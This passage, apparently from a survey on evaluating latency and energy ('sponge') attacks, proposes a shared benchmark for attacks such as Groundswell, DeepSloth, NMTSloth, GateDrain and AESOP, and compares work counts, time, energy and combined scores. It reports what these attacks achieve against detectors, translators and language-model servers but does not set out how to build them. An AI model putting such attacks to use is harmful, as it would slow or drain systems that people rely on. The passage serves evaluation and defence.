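Larger gaps are more reliable. In its published example, NMTSloth added about 740 times as much latency as Groundswell, a gap far larger than the differences between devices in the Overload tests. Some energy comparisons need only an estimate of power. At an assumed 300 watts, Groundswell's extra 26.2 milliseconds would use about 8 joules, roughly 7,000 times the 1.09 millijoules that uniform inputs add. Groundswell would still add more energy if the real power were several times lower.

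These results still don't show which attack is more harmful, because that depends on how the system is used. An extra 19.5 seconds may only annoy someone waiting for a translation, while 26 milliseconds could matter in a car.

### A shared test

A shared test would run all four attacks on the same two devices, a Jetson board to represent small devices and a server GPU to represent data centres. One team could run all four victim models on both. Testing uniform inputs would also require a chip that skips zeros, or a simulator of one, and those energy figures would be reported separately.

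The organisers would fix the settings before anyone optimised an attack. For a detector, these include image size, numerical precision, the confidence threshold, the NMS software and the maximum number of candidates. For a translator, they include the output limit and the decoding method. Batch size matters for every model. Rathnasuriya and colleagues report an attack that increased memory use by 12% with two images in a batch but only 1.8% with 16. Gu and colleagues suggest measuring NMS attacks on a system with its usual protections in place, since an attack that works only with those protections off poses little practical threat.

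For each pair of normal and attacked inputs, the software would record the work count, the time each stage takes and the energy used, from the same run. Chen and colleagues came close to this in the Overload experiments, recording the number of candidates entering NMS, the number of boxes leaving it and the total time for detection and NMS. They found more than 20,000 candidates in over 90% of attacked images on YOLOv5s, and in over 60% on the smaller YOLOv5n. Adding an energy reading and a separate time for NMS would show how much time and energy each extra candidate adds.

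The test also needs a normal workload. A detector would receive frames at a camera's usual rate, and a server would receive ordinary users' requests at several fixed rates. GateDrain's effect on ordinary users depended heavily on the request rate, so researchers could make such an attack look mild or severe by choosing the rate afterwards. The organisers should publish results for every rate.

Testing each model separately can miss attacks such as AESOP, which target chains of models. Gu and colleagues report that choosing the path through the chain that required the most computation increased FLOPs by a factor of up to 2,407, compared with 117 for the strongest attack on a single model in the same chain. At least one of the test systems should therefore be a chain of models with a measurable final outcome, such as the number of inputs processed on time.

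Finally, a team that did not develop the attacks should repeat the test with newly optimised inputs. The *SoK* test of NICGSlowDown was only partly independent, because four of the seven researchers had developed that attack. It closely reproduced the original effect, with captions 5.8 times as long as normal ones, but EVADE found that several NMS attacks failed on other models or datasets. Gu and colleagues note that almost all results on language-model servers and agents come from a single group using a single configuration, and that nobody knows whether other groups or configurations would produce similar results.

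The full test requires 120 attacked runs, plus normal runs for comparison, because it covers four attacks, two devices, three request rates and five newly optimised versions of each attack. A smaller test could still determine whether DeepSloth or Groundswell adds more time on a particular Jetson and network connection.

### Counts or physical units

Work counts usually stay the same when the hardware changes, so another laboratory can check them without buying the original graphics card. If an attack produces 19,000 candidates on an RTX 3090, it should produce about the same number on a Jetson that runs the same model with the same settings. Gu and colleagues report that the EVADE team preferred counts to latency because of this consistency across hardware.

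Counts still depend on the settings. For example, YOLOv5 could not produce 19,000 candidates from a 320 × 320 pixel image, because it makes only 6,300 predictions at that size. Researchers also have to count the right thing, which for NMS is the number of boxes entering it rather than leaving it.

A correct and reproducible count can still be a poor guide to harm. Groundswell multiplied the number of candidate boxes by 188 but total time by only 2.7. On MobileNet-V2, images from the genetic algorithm raised activation density while estimated energy fell. Drivers are affected by the delay and battery owners by the energy used, not by the number of boxes or non-zero activations.

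For these reasons, researchers should judge how serious an attack is by time and energy, and use counts to explain and check the result. If a second laboratory finds the same count but a different time, the difference probably comes from the hardware or software. If the count is different too, the attack or a setting such as the confidence threshold has probably changed.

Recording counts and times together could also help resolve the disagreement between EVADE and Overload over how much an attack can slow NMS on a GPU. Timing NMS alone on Overload's attacked images, and recording the number of candidates, would show whether the extra time comes from NMS or from elsewhere in the pipeline.

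Counts are also the better choice when hardware is likely to change soon. Latency measured on a 2017 graphics card is a poor guide to latency on a current card, but an operator can time the same model on new hardware and use an old count to estimate the delay. The estimate is most reliable when the original paper gives enough pairs of counts and times to show whether time rises in proportion to the count or faster.

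### One score or several values

Gu and colleagues reject the idea of a single score, arguing that no one number captures a latency attack. A single score would be easier to use than a record with ten rows, however. Researchers could use it to rank attacks and track whether defences are improving, and operators could use it to decide which threat to deal with first.

One problem with a single score is that the ranking depends on the weights, which the measurements don't determine. If the score is the geometric mean of the latency factor and the added milliseconds, which gives both equal weight, DeepSloth scores √(22 × 10.5) = 15.2 and Groundswell √(2.7 × 26.2) = 8.4. If the added milliseconds have 80% of the weight instead, DeepSloth scores 12.2 and Groundswell 16.6. Groundswell ranks first whenever the latency factor has less than about 30% of the weight.

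A score that included energy would also need a figure for DeepSloth and Groundswell, whose energy figures are missing. Treating the missing figures as no increase would make both attacks look less harmful. Leaving energy out of their scores would mean that the four scores measured different things, and could encourage researchers to skip any measurement likely to lower their attack's rank.

One attack is clearly a greater threat than another, without any weighting of the measures, if it adds more time and energy on the same system, requires fewer resources from the attacker and is harder to notice. Attacks often involve a trade-off, however. Groundswell's strongest setting causes a longer delay than its least conspicuous one but loses far more of the original detections. Although both results come from the same attack, detector and graphics card, deciding which setting is more dangerous still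 requires a judgement about how much stealth matters relative to delay.

An operator can make that judgement for a particular service by putting a price on each kind of harm. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2 and each late answer costs a 1-cent refund. An attack that adds 5 GPU-hours and delays 100 answers costs $11, while one that adds 1 GPU-hour and delays 2,000 answers costs $22. For a service that pays no refunds, the same attacks cost $10 and $2, so the first is worse. If researchers publish the GPU-hours and the number of late answers separately, the operators of both services can calculate the score they need.
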